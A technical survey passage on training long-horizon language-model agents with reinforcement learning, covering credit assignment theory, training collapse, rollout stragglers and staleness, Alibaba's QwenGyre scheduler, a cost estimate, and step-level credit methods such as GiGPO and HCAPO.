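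The returns get worse only if the information per token keeps falling, as it does when rollouts get longer. A low number of bits per token isn't enough on its own. If reinforcement learning always needed a million times as much computing power as pretraining for the same progress, it would start far behind but improve just as much with each further doubling. Progress on long tasks continued despite these worsening returns. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3, although reinforcement learning was not the only thing that had changed.

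### Which steps deserve the credit

Credit assignment would be hard even if the agent succeeded half the time, when each score carries a full bit of information. When a rollout fails, GRPO makes its good steps less likely along with the bad ones. These errors average out over many rollouts, because good steps appear in more successes than bad ones do. But the more noise the other steps add, the more rollouts the developer has to pay for.

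Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out how this noise grows with the horizon. At each step of their task, the model identifies a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The next digit is random whatever the model answers, so it is obvious that each reward depends only on the answer just given.

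The researchers then made the learning algorithm behave as if the task were longer. It credited each reward to the action that produced it and to all earlier actions, multiplying the credit by γ for each step back. They set γ = 1 − 2/(*h* + 1), where *h* acts as the horizon. With *h* = 1, γ is zero and each action gets credit only for its own reward. With *h* = 256, γ is about 0.992, and each action also gets credit for many later rewards that it did not affect.

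These later rewards are pure noise. If a single reward has variance *v*, the one that comes *k* steps later adds γ²ᵏ × *v*, and the sum over all later steps is *v* × (*h* + 1/*h* − 2)/4. The variance of the whole update, or gradient, has the same form:

gradient variance ≈ Σ + Π × (*h* + 1/*h* − 2)

Here Σ is the variance the task would have in any case, and Π sets the size of the noise from misplaced credit. Both are matrices, since a model has many parameters, but one can read them as single numbers. If Σ were 100 and Π were 1, the variance would be 108 at a horizon of 10, 198 at 100 and 1,098 at 1,000. The horizon hardly affects the variance when it is short, but at long horizons the variance grows almost in proportion to it.

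Averaging over twice as much data halves the variance, so the amount of data needed should, like the variance, be a constant plus a multiple of the horizon. To test this, Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon *h* from 1 to 256 and counted how many digits models of different sizes had to see before they named 99% of them correctly. Plotted against *h*, the counts lay close to a straight line. The fit was worse for short horizons and for larger models, and at very short horizons the count fell as *h* rose, which the researchers suspect was caused by poorly chosen training settings.

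The formula assumes that steps are independent, but an agent's steps are not. If the parsing function is wrong at step 40, the next hundred steps go differently. With independent steps, the model also doesn't need to explore, because it gets a useful reward at every step no matter what it did before. The result therefore accounts only for the effect of poor credit assignment. On a real long task, the model also has to find successes, and the effort this takes can grow much faster than the horizon.

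Hilton and colleagues relate their result to Cotra's 2020 forecast of how much computing power transformative AI would require. The forecast assumed that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which combined the length of a task with how rare and noisy its rewards are. The digit experiment supports linear growth, but with a constant added. Hilton and colleagues consider it unclear whether any realistic task is long enough for the constant to stop mattering.

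Linear growth is mild compared with the fall in success rates above. It also suggests that a remedy has to keep the rewards of unrelated steps out of each step's score. Methods that score steps individually are meant to do this.

### A theorem that seems to disagree

In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved that the number of episodes needed for learning has to grow only with powers of log *H*, where *H* is the horizon. This appears to make the horizon almost irrelevant, and it contradicts a 2018 conjecture by Jiang and Agarwal that the number must grow at least in proportion to some power of *H*. The result is for tabular environments, where the states and actions are limited enough in number that the learner can keep a table with an entry for each combination. It also assumes that the total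 reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, however long the episode is.

The proof starts by building a finite list of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), at least one of which must be close to the best. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed depends only on its logarithm, which grows slowly with *H*. Whenever the learner takes an action in some state, it records what happened. It uses these records to simulate how other policies would have done, so it doesn't have to test the candidates one at a time. It runs a new episode only if the records are likely to run out.

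Training on long tasks still takes a lot of computation, because the theorem bounds only the number of episodes, and longer episodes take more computation. Going from 200 steps to 2,000 raises the bound on the number of episodes by a factor of between two and three. Each episode is also ten times as long, so the bound on the total number of steps rises by a factor of 20 to 30. The theorem is also compatible with the digit experiment, because if the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the horizon, the number of episodes of that length stays roughly constant.

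The number of states is a bigger obstacle. The main term of the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. For a language-model agent, the state includes the whole context. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion possible contexts of two tokens, and longer tasks produce longer contexts. The method also reuses records from states the learner has visited before, but an agent building a library will almost never see exactly the same context twice.

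The theorem does show that the difficulty of learning a long task depends on more than its length. Two 200-step tasks can differ hugely in difficulty, and a useful theory has to explain why.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes an explanation for why agents can learn much faster than the worst case suggests. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns any reward, and the learner has to try sequences until it finds that one. With *A* actions per step and *T* steps, there are *A*ᵀ sequences. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case estimate is about 10²⁵ steps of play. Two standard algorithms, one of them PPO, learned it in under 1.5 million steps.

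To account for the difference, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a very simple learning algorithm. From the current state, it tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions. It completes each of these *m* times by acting at random until the end of the episode, and averages the final scores. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. This takes *T*² × *A*ᵏ × *m* steps of play in total, which one can also write as

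steps needed = *T*² × *A*ᴴ, where *H* = *k* + log_A(*m*)

The effective horizon, *H*, is calculated using the *k* and *m* that make it smallest while still giving at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It is roughly how far ahead the learner must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide. In this formula, the number of steps grows only with the square of the real length *T*, but exponentially with *H*. For Freeway, *H* is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. That figure is still too high, but far closer than 10²⁵.

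In their examples, the effective horizon *H* depends on how the environment gives rewards. If only one perfect sequence of actions earns a reward, *H* is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, *H* is close to 1 and barely depends on the task's length. *H* does not change if the environment adds up those rewards and gives the total at the end, because random completions still score better on average after a good action than after a bad one.

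So a late reward need not be a serious obstacle if it reflects partial success. The trouble comes when it is also all-or-nothing. For the date library, rewarding the agent at the end of the run for the share of tests passed should make exploration much easier than rewarding it only if every test passes, even though it gets a single number either way.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 small environments from Atari games and two other collections, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. For each environment, they used a complete table of its states to calculate a bound, based on the effective horizon, on the training steps needed, and compared it with the number PPO needed. Where PPO found the best policy, ranking the environments by this bound had a correlation of 0.81 with ranking them by the steps PPO needed. The correlation was 0.24 for the worst-case formula and 0.69 for the best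 rival theory. In 104 of the environments, the learner could do as well as possible by picking the action with the highest average score when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

Random play has almost no chance of building a library, but the algorithm can complete its trial runs with any starting policy, and a better policy shortens the effective horizon, *H*. Suppose an agent has ten sensible options at each step and finishes the job often enough that 100 attempts can tell a good option from a bad one. Then *k* is 1, *m* is 100, and *H* is 1 + log₁₀(100) = 3, whether the job has 50 steps or 500. If the agent almost never finishes from any option, *m* must be very large and *H* approaches the length of the task. The theory also predicted well how starting from a pre-trained policy would change the amount of play PPO needed in 82 of the environments.

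This makes precise the claim that reinforcement learning works only from a strong base. It also explains why training on shorter tasks first can help, since an agent that has learned to finish short tasks starts long ones with a better policy.

The theory has gaps when applied to language models. It covers only environments in which the same action always has the same result, and *H* is hard to work out without a complete table of the environment. It also doesn't account for generalisation. A language model that learns to read error messages properly in one library will do so in the next, whereas the simple algorithm learns only one sequence of actions for one task. The effective horizon is still useful for reasoning about how hard a task is for an agent, but its value can't be looked up.

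### Training that collapses

Sparse rewards slow learning, but training can also make an agent worse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four simple tasks: choosing between two gambles, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and buying products in the simulated shop WebShop. Each update used 16 rollouts from each of eight starting situations, and each rollout had at most five turns.

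Scores on the gambling task and Sokoban rose, then collapsed, with both GRPO and PPO. PPO usually took longer to collapse on both tasks, probably because its critic gave smoother estimates. On WebShop, where the model did well from the start, neither method collapsed. The model's reasoning about the gambles was varied early in training, but later it repeated the same phrases almost word for word. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, in which training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that happened to earn rewards, the model uses it more, and the next batch of rollouts contains fewer alternatives.

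On the frozen lake with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply around update 40, an early warning of the collapse in average reward around update 90. The size of the updates spiked around the same time, and recovery was unlikely after such a spike. The loss of spread is the mixed-group problem again, since rollouts that all turn out alike leave little to compare.

The remedy was to train only on the starting situations whose rollouts differed most in reward. With PPO on the frozen lake task, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The filtering helped GRPO less. Combined with two changes to the update rule, it also improved final scores.

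In Sokoban, the model's reasoning still shrank from an average of 307 tokens at the start to about 90 after 200 updates. Some successful rollouts contained reasoning that was incoherent or described things that weren't there. These rollouts get the same outcome reward as successes the model had thought through, so training reinforces both.

*RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), revised how to recognise a collapse. The first study had treated entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, as one of the warning signs. The second found that reasoning can stay varied and still be useless. The model writes something different each time, but what it writes no longer depends on the situation, a failure the paper calls template collapse.

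To detect reasoning that fits every situation equally well, the researchers used the model's own probabilities to guess which situation in the batch each piece of reasoning most likely came from. For reasoning of this kind, the guesses are no better than chance. One measure based on this method had a correlation of 0.39 with success across training runs, while entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. The measure is therefore a better indicator than entropy, though still a loose one.

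Wang, Gui and colleagues argue that groups with nearly equal rewards actively harm training. The training objective has other terms besides the reward, such as the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference version. When the researchers sorted the situations by how much their rewards varied, the part of the update that came from the reward grew with the variation, while the part from the other terms stayed the same. When a group's rewards don't vary at all, the other terms therefore still change the model, but those changes have nothing to do with the task.

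Groups with tiny differences in reward are a problem too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four rollouts score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if one had succeeded and three had failed completely. If the small difference was luck, the model learns from noise as strongly as it would from a real difference.

The researchers ranked the situations by reward variation and trained four models, one on each quarter of the ranking. Success fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the quarter with the least. Filtering out low-variation situations raised the best score of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on the frozen lake. With GRPO, filtering raised the best score by 9 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3 on the frozen lake. Filtering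 stopped helping when the environment was highly random, because the rewards then varied for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

Both studies used small models, mostly on games and short problems, so neither shows how often a large agent collapses over hundreds of steps. The mechanism should matter more on long tasks, because they produce more groups in which every rollout fails. Filtering out those groups keeps them from harming training, but it doesn't give the agent any successful rollouts to learn from.

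## What long rollouts cost in time and computing power

A developer whose agent rarely succeeds can run more rollouts, but long rollouts take a lot of computation and delay training. A developer with enough money can spread the computation over more chips, but extra chips do much less to reduce the delay.

Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so updates come one after another. If every update waits for a three-hour rollout, 1,000 updates take 3,000 hours, or 125 days. With ten-minute rollouts, they take about a week. More chips can run more rollouts side by side, but they can't run step 150 of the date-library job before step 149 returns its result. *Laminar* (2025), which describes a training system, notes that running more rollouts at once doesn't shorten the wait for the longest ones, and that putting more chips on each rollout speeds it up only marginally.

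### Stragglers

How long training waits for rollouts depends on the slowest ones, which engineers call stragglers. GRPO compares a group of rollouts on the same task, so it can't calculate an advantage for any of them until they all have scores. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pacemaker*, profiled training on software tasks with eight rollouts per group. In one group, seven rollouts finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470, so the finished ones sat unused for more than five minutes. Of the 64 groups in one update, the first 48 were complete after 314 seconds, and the last 16 took another 187.

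If each rollout has a probability *F* of finishing within a given time, and the rollouts are independent, then

P(all *K* rollouts have finished) = *F*ᴷ

Suppose 99% of rollouts finish within three hours. A group of 16 rollouts then has an 85% chance of finishing in that time. But an update that uses 32 such groups needs 512 rollouts, and the chance that all of them finish within three hours is only 0.6%.

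Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QWENGYRE*, measured far longer rollouts at Alibaba. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters built software libraries from written descriptions, the same kind of job as building the date library. Its rollouts averaged 1.93 hours, but the slowest of the 16 attempts at a task averaged 2.96 hours. For almost one task in ten, the slowest attempt took at least four hours.

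### Two ways to arrange the chips

The simplest arrangement uses one pool of chips for both rollouts and training. All the chips run rollouts until the batch is complete, then switch to training, and then switch back. While the last few rollouts finish, most of the chips are idle.

The usual alternative is to divide the chips into two fixed pools that work at the same time. One pool runs rollouts continuously, and the other trains whenever enough rollouts are ready. The split is hard to choose because the training chips sit idle if rollouts arrive slowly, and the rollout chips may have to stop and wait for training if rollouts arrive quickly. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) tried different splits of eight chips and found that chips could be idle for up to 60% of the time an update took.

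Some systems pause unfinished rollouts when an update is due and resume them afterwards with the new weights, so the update doesn't have to wait for them. However, *Bidirectional Resource Scheduling for Disaggregated and Asynchronous RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that the next update is still delayed if too few rollouts are ready for it. Loading new weights also invalidates the intermediate results that the chips had stored for each paused rollout's context. As *Laminar* notes, the chips have to recompute these results after every interruption, which takes longer the more history a rollout has.

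### The price of not waiting

Systems that don't wait have to train on rollouts that an older version of the model began. The staleness of a rollout is the number of updates the model has received since that version. If version 10 begins the date library and the rollout enters training when the model is at version 13, its staleness is 3. The update may then correct mistakes that version 13 no longer makes. GRPO's ratio between a token's current and original probability partly compensates for this, but less reliably the more the two versions differ.

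Two fixed pools produce staler data than one shared pool because rollouts continue while the model is training. With the same settings, *KnitTrans* (2026) found that their data was about one update staler on average.

Until 2025, most large systems waited for every rollout to finish before updating the model, and the exceptions usually let the model get only one or two updates ahead of the version generating the rollouts. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction. It gave three quarters of the chips to rollouts and loaded new weights into rollouts still in progress, so a single rollout could contain text by several versions of the model. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics took 14.8 hours instead of 41.0, with practically the same final score.

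Training on stale rollouts worked only with a change to PPO. Ordinary PPO limits how far an update may move the model from the version that produced the rollout. When the rollout is stale, this limit pulls the model back towards an older, weaker version of itself. The corrected method measures the limit from a more recent version. Fu and colleagues varied the maximum staleness and tested both methods on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model trained with no staleness scored 42.0.

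| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Corrected PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the correction, a staleness of up to 8 lowered performance by about a point at most. The exact figures are probably noisy, since each comes from a single training run and there is an odd dip at 4 in the uncorrected column.

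Staleness may hurt training more when rollouts have many steps. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by alternating between reasoning and running code. It averaged 45.1% on six benchmarks when training waited for the rollouts and 29.2% when it didn't. For an 8-billion-parameter model that answered in a single response, the average fell less, from 41.1% to 36.3%. The models differ in more than the number of steps, so the comparison is only suggestive.

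Not waiting did save a great deal of time. In the single-response setting, an update took 26 seconds instead of 97.

Li and colleagues then worked out which part of the staleness was avoidable. Some of it builds up while a rollout is in progress, and some while it waits in a queue after finishing. If rollouts arrive faster than training can use them, the developer can discard some without slowing training, and the rest will be fresher. But discarding the stalest would remove mostly long rollouts, which tend to come from harder problems. The researchers' filter therefore also checks how much the model's probabilities for the opening of a rollout have changed since the model wrote it. The filter can keep a long rollout if the current model might equally well have written it.

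With this filter, the model that ran code averaged 47.9%, slightly better than with waiting. Filtering by age alone gave 45.8%. In the single-response setting, an update with the filter took 28 seconds, which preserved nearly all of the time saving.

To avoid wasting long rollouts, the system used to train the model Solar Open 2 also excludes only the tokens that are too stale and trains on the rest of the rollout, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The system generates several batches of rollouts before the first update, because otherwise the short ones would arrive first and the model might learn a false connection between length and reward.

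Another option is to stop sampling a group of attempts for each task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model attempts each task once and a critic supplies the baseline, so a rollout can enter training as soon as it finishes. The method also excludes any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. In the paper's tests, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while the new method trained stably for around 1,000. The developers of GLM-5.2 adopted the method.

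Most of that stability seems to come from excluding tokens, because GRPO with the same exclusion rule didn't collapse either. Single rollouts added a smaller gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30-billion-parameter test model improved from 23.0% to 27.0% with the improved GRPO and to 29.8% with the full method.

Tian and colleagues reuse recent rollouts so that training needs fewer new ones. This sped up training by up to 2.06 times with no loss of performance. The choice of what to reuse matters, because reusing a fixed share of the previous rollouts slowed learning and lowered the final score.

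Most of this evidence comes from mathematics tasks, with fairly small models and rollouts that last minutes. In that setting, with careful handling, training on rollouts from a version of the model that is a few updates old can be nearly harmless. It is much less certain that this holds for rollouts of several hours.

### How QwenGyre moves chips between jobs

Alibaba's QwenGyre, from September 2026, is designed to use idle chips without increasing staleness. The agents in its experiments work through Claude Code, a closed harness with no general way to pause and resume a live task. If the model stops responding, the harness may stall or time out, and the attempt fails for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions. When rollouts and training share a pool of chips in the usual way, training therefore can't start until every rollout has ended.

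QwenGyre keeps the harness and the agent's files on separate machines from the chips, and routes every model request through a relay. The relay can send a request to any chip that is currently serving rollouts, so other chips can switch to training while the harness keeps running.

The system divides the chips into cells. For the 122-billion-parameter model, 32 machines form eight cells, and each cell can serve 144 rollouts at once. A cell may leave for training when

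unfinished rollouts ≤ capacity of all cells still serving rollouts − capacity of one cell

In one configuration, the system starts by queuing 1,792 rollouts, or three and a half batches of 512. Its eight cells can each run 144 rollouts at once, for a total of 1,152. When 784 rollouts have finished, the remaining 1,008 fit on seven cells, so the system can release the eighth. It can release a second cell after another 144 have finished. The system also requires enough complete groups to be ready for training, because otherwise a released cell would still sit idle.

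A switch then works like this:

1. The cell stops accepting requests.
2. The relay redirects its rollouts to other cells, which can copy the stored intermediate results instead of recomputing them.
3. The cell unloads the software state for rollouts and loads what it needs for training.
4. It takes small portions of the batch from a shared queue and computes its part of the update. Faster cells take more portions.
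5. After a short series of updates, the cell returns to rollouts with the new weights.

Switching to training takes 8.5 seconds on average and switching back takes 3.5, which is negligible next to two-hour rollouts. Training can also begin on completed groups before the rest of the batch arrives.

To compare designs fairly, Wang and colleagues gave them the same average staleness. If the system makes μ updates before it sends out new weights, and starts φ extra batches of rollouts in advance, then

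average staleness = φ + (μ − 1)/2

One shared pool with μ = 4 and φ = 0 uses its four batches at a staleness of 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. QwenGyre has the same average with μ = 3 and φ = 0.5, as do two fixed pools with μ = 1 and φ = 1.5. The table shows how long 12 updates took on 32 machines.

| Design | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two fixed pools of 16 machines | 25.1 |
| The same, but training starts before the batch is complete | 22.2 |
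| One shared pool | 23.2 |
| 28 shared machines and 4 that only run rollouts, with the early start | 19.2 |
| QwenGyre | 16.1 |

Moving machines from training to rollouts made the fixed pools slower. With 8 machines for training and 24 for rollouts, the 12 updates took 27.0 hours. Rollouts tend to finish in bursts, and the smaller training pool took longer to process each burst, which delayed the new weights and the next set of rollouts.

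Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its score on *NL2Repo-Bench* rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. QwenGyre completed 48 updates in 75.4 hours, compared with 91.5 hours for one shared pool and 134.6 hours for two fixed pools. The advantage over the shared pool was modest because 61% of the tasks had at least one attempt that took four hours or more, and many attempts ended at about the same time, near the time limit, so few chips could be released early. The fixed pools were slowest because their training chips couldn't run rollouts during the long waits.

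Scores during training were about the same under all three designs, so the extra speed did not hurt learning. All three designs had equal amounts of staleness, so this result doesn't show that staleness is harmless.

Qu and colleagues have since criticised QwenGyre's rule for switching because it doesn't account for how long the training will take compared with the remaining rollouts. In their test of a fixed threshold on 96 chips, 64 moved to training once three quarters of the groups were complete. Those 64 finished the available work and then were idle for 287 seconds while the other 32 worked on the remaining rollouts.

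Their system, Pacemaker, predicts both durations and switches when they match. It also prioritizes groups that are nearly complete, because GRPO can't use a group until every attempt in it has finished. If 56 finished attempts are spread evenly across eight groups of eight, GRPO can't use any of them yet, but the same 56 attempts could fill seven groups. Pacemaker was 1.30 to 1.84 times as fast as QwenGyre and two older systems, but the rollouts lasted only minutes, so its advantage on tasks of several hours is unknown.

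### Attempts that run out of time

When an attempt reaches its time limit before the agent declares the job done, QwenGyre scores whatever work exists at that point. Giving every such attempt a zero would treat a date library that lacks only its packaging files the same as an empty folder. During this training, another model, Qwen 3.7-Max, graded the code using independently written tests.

When grading fails, the system retries it on the same files until it succeeds or an overall time budget runs out. If time runs out, the system leaves the attempt out of training, because a score of zero would be misleading when the quality of the work is unknown.

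With the 122-billion-parameter model, 6.25% of rollouts hit the harness's time limit and still counted, while 0.87% used up the overall budget. Qwen 3.8 used up the overall budget much more often. Its longest rollout did so in 38% of the tasks with complete timing records. Excluding these rollouts removes mostly slow ones, which could bias training towards approaches that finish quickly.

### Rollouts that branch

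A short rollout is a single transcript that training can use unchanged. Compaction, which replaces the agent's history with a summary, splits the transcript in two, because everything the agent writes afterwards depends on the summary. If the system joined the two parts, it would train the model to write the later steps from a context it didn't have when it wrote them. Sub-agents complicate the record further, because each is another instance of the model with its own context, working on a part of the job that the main agent gave it.

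QwenGyre stores each rollout as a tree. Text that several contexts share appears once, and a new branch begins wherever the contexts diverge. At a compaction, one branch contains the agent's next action in the old context, and another contains the request for a summary and the summary. The work after the compaction starts a new path whose input includes the summary.

In one rollout, an agent built a Python toolkit for data analysis with nine packages. Its 636 requests to the model formed ten paths through the tree. Three belonged to the main agent, including one that ended in a summary, and seven to sub-agents. Written out separately, the ten paths contain 1,716 messages, of which 369 are repeats. Some branches came from problems during the rollout. One sub-agent was cut off partway. The main agent later ran 259 tests, which all passed, but then found that several packages were missing and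 started another sub-agent to finish the work.

Training on every path would be slow and would count the shared text several times, so QwenGyre keeps at most five paths per rollout. It takes the main agent's working paths first, then its summaries, then the sub-agents' working paths, then their summaries. For the data toolkit, that would mean all three of the main agent's paths and two from sub-agents. A token that appears in several of the chosen paths counts only once. The system also averages the loss over all the chosen tokens in a rollout, so a rollout with many sub-agents has no more influence than one with none.

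Over 42 updates, keeping five paths gave the same training scores as keeping all of them and cut the time spent computing updates by 25%. Keeping only one path cut that time by 59%, but the scores were lower and the updates less stable, so some of the discarded paths were evidently useful for training.

All the chosen paths get the same advantage, so a careless summary in a successful rollout gets as much credit as a good one. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 considered this problem serious enough to freeze the sub-agents and train only the agent that directs them. Zarov and colleagues instead trained teams of up to nine agents, all with the same weights and the same advantage, on episodes of over five hours. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% in 200 updates, so shared credit can work, at least when there is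 enough data to average out the noise.

Besides compaction, dropping old tool outputs can keep a long rollout within its context. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent that keeps all of its reasoning and commands but only the five most recent tool outputs, replacing each older one with a short marker. Under a limit of 128,000 tokens, the reward improved steadily with this rule and stayed flat without it. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, 67% of rollouts produced a valid answer, compared with 99.9% at 128,000. A rollout that runs out of context before answering uses almost as much computation as any other, but it can't provide a successful attempt to learn from.

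The rule suits searching, where old results are often redundant, better than it would suit building a library.

### An estimate of the bill

Wang and colleagues don't give a total cost for training Qwen 3.8, but their settings allow an estimate. Each update on library-building tasks uses 32 tasks with 16 rollouts each. The paper states these numbers for its *NL2Repo-Bench* runs in general, with no exception for the larger model. It also gives 700,000 tokens per rollout and four cells of 48 machines, so

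48 updates × 32 tasks × 16 rollouts = 24,576 rollouts

24,576 rollouts × 700,000 tokens ≈ 17 billion tokens

192 machines × 75.4 hours ≈ 14,500 machine-hours

Each rollout took about 35 minutes of one machine's time, including training. The paper doesn't give the number of chips per machine. If it is eight, which is common, the run used about 116,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $230,000, or a little over $9 per rollout. This is close to the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues assumed for an attempt of 500,000 tokens. The estimate excludes the machines that ran the harness, the model that graded the code, and any failed runs.

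The paper gives a total limit of 384 simultaneous rollouts for the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with so many attempts of four hours or more. Over 75.4 hours, that limit would allow an average of only about 1.2 hours per rollout. If the limit applied to each of the four cells instead, rollouts could average up to 4.7 hours, and the numbers would agree. If the batches were actually smaller, there would be fewer rollouts and tokens, but the machine-hours would stay the same.

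On the same machines, the shared pool would have used about 17,600 machine-hours and the fixed pools about 25,800. Better scheduling therefore saved between 3,000 and 11,000 machine-hours on a run that improved the score by six percentage points.

### What better scheduling cannot shorten

Even a perfect schedule has to wait for the rollouts themselves. Suppose a task's slowest attempt takes *L* hours on average, and the system allows at most *b* batches to be in progress at once. Then, however many chips the developer buys,

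average time per update ≥ *L* / *b*

For the 122-billion-parameter model, *L* was 2.96 hours and *b* was 3.5 in the configuration described above. The minimum is about 0.85 hours per update, or 35 days for 1,000 updates. QwenGyre took 1.34 hours per update. Halving the minimum would require seven batches in progress, and by the staleness formula, average staleness would rise from 1.5 to at least 3. A developer can therefore speed up training by accepting more staleness, but only until old rollouts start to harm learning.

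The remaining option is to reduce *L*. Short time limits do this, but the agent then gets less practice at the later parts of the task. A model that runs faster or needs fewer steps also reduces *L*.

Agents can also divide a task and work on it in parallel. Zarov and colleagues limited clock time during training, so that a team earned more reward if its members worked at the same time. Across 12 benchmarks, the trained teams scored about as well as a single agent that used the same number of tokens, and their estimated time was roughly a third as long. Using teams did not help on the coding benchmarks, perhaps because more of that work has to be done in order, as with the date library.

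## Judging single steps as well as the final result

GRPO gets a single number from a two-hour rollout and gives every step the same advantage. Because each rollout costs about $9, it makes sense to learn more from each one before paying for more. Step-level methods give each step its own advantage, so training can reinforce a good edit without also reinforcing the bad one before it.

The environment still provides only a final result, so the step scores have to come from somewhere else. A developer can compare rollouts that passed through the same state, train a second model to score steps, or ask the model in hindsight which steps mattered.

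### One repair under four scoring rules

Suppose the tests for the date library fail with an import error because the parsing function is in the wrong folder. Four rollouts start from this point. Three of them dismiss the error as harmless and declare the job done, so they fail. The fourth takes three steps:

1. It rewrites the parsing function, which was already correct, and gets the same import error.
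2. It moves the file to the right folder, and the tests pass.
3. It declares the job done.

GRPO gives all three steps an advantage of +1.73, although the first was a waste of time.

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) adds a comparison between steps that start from the same state. As *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, GiGPO takes a group of rollouts and collects all the steps where the agent saw the same observation. It then calculates each step's discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by a factor γ once for every remaining step. It applies GRPO's formula to these returns to get a step advantage, then adds this to the rollout's ordinary advantage with a fixed weight.

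In the example, the import error appeared five times, twice in the successful rollout and once in each of the three failed ones. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.81 for the rewrite, 0.9 for the move and 0 for each failure. Their mean is 0.342 and their standard deviation is about 0.42, so the rewrite scores +1.11, the move +1.33 and each failure −0.81. The wasted rewrite gets less credit than the useful move only because it was further from the reward. Without the discount, both would score +1.22.

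GiGPO also depends on finding matches. The third step has none, because no other rollout got the tests to pass. Two rollouts may also produce the same error message for different reasons, such as a misplaced file in one and a misspelt name in the other, so the right action in one can be wrong in the other.

A process reward model is a separate model that scores steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AgentPRM, which rates each action by its promise and its progress towards the goal. It learns with temporal-difference estimation, which adjusts the estimate at one step towards the estimate at the next. Promise can be read as the chance of success after a step, and progress as the change in that chance. If the model estimates the chance at 25% when the error appears, 25% after the rewrite, 95% after the move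 and 100% at the end, the three steps score 0, +0.70 and +0.05 for progress.

Wang and colleagues also mention a design that uses the results of extra rollouts as training targets. This would take a lot of computation on a long task. Eight continuations from every step of a 200-step job would mean 1,600 partial rollouts, as much work as 800 complete ones, and the harness would have to restore the files as they were at each step.

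Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid both the second model and the extra rollouts. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and computes how probable each action would have been if the model had known how the task would end. For an action of *L* tokens, leaving out a setting that sharpens the differences, the hindsight score is

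*h*ₜ = exp( (1/*L*) × Σ log π(token | history, outcome) )

HCAPO divides each step's score, *h*ₜ, by the average score in the rollout and keeps the ratio within set limits. It then multiplies the step's discounted return by this ratio, normalizes the results across the group, and adds them to the GRPO advantage with a fixed weight.

Suppose the hindsight scores are 0.2 for the rewrite, 0.9 for the move and 0.7 for declaring the job done. Their average is 0.6, so the ratios are 0.33, 1.5 and 1.17, and the adjusted returns are 0.27, 1.35 and 1.17. The three failures have returns of zero. Normalizing over all six steps gives scores of −0.34, +1.55 and +1.23 for the rewrite, the move and the declaration. HCAPO replaces negative scores in successful rollouts with zero, so the rewrite gets 0.

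| Step | GRPO | GiGPO step score | AgentPRM progress | HCAPO step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the function | +1.73 | +1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the file | +1.73 | +1.33 | +0.70 | +1.55 |
| Declares the job done | +1.73 | no match | +0.05 | +1.23 |

The scores are on different scales, but the order within each column shows which steps each method rewards most. HCAPO separates the useful step from the wasted one much better than GiGPO does. However, HCAPO adds its score to GRPO's, so the rewrite still gets the full +1.73. HCAPO can give a useful step extra credit, but it never makes a useless step in a successful rollout less likely.

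HCAPO also departs from its underlying theory, in which a step earns extra credit if knowing the outcome makes the action more probable. In place of the action's probability without that knowledge, HCAPO uses the rollout's average hindsight score. Declaring the job done after the tests pass is the obvious action whether or not the model knows the outcome, but HCAPO still gives it a bonus because its hindsight score is above average.

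### Results on short tasks

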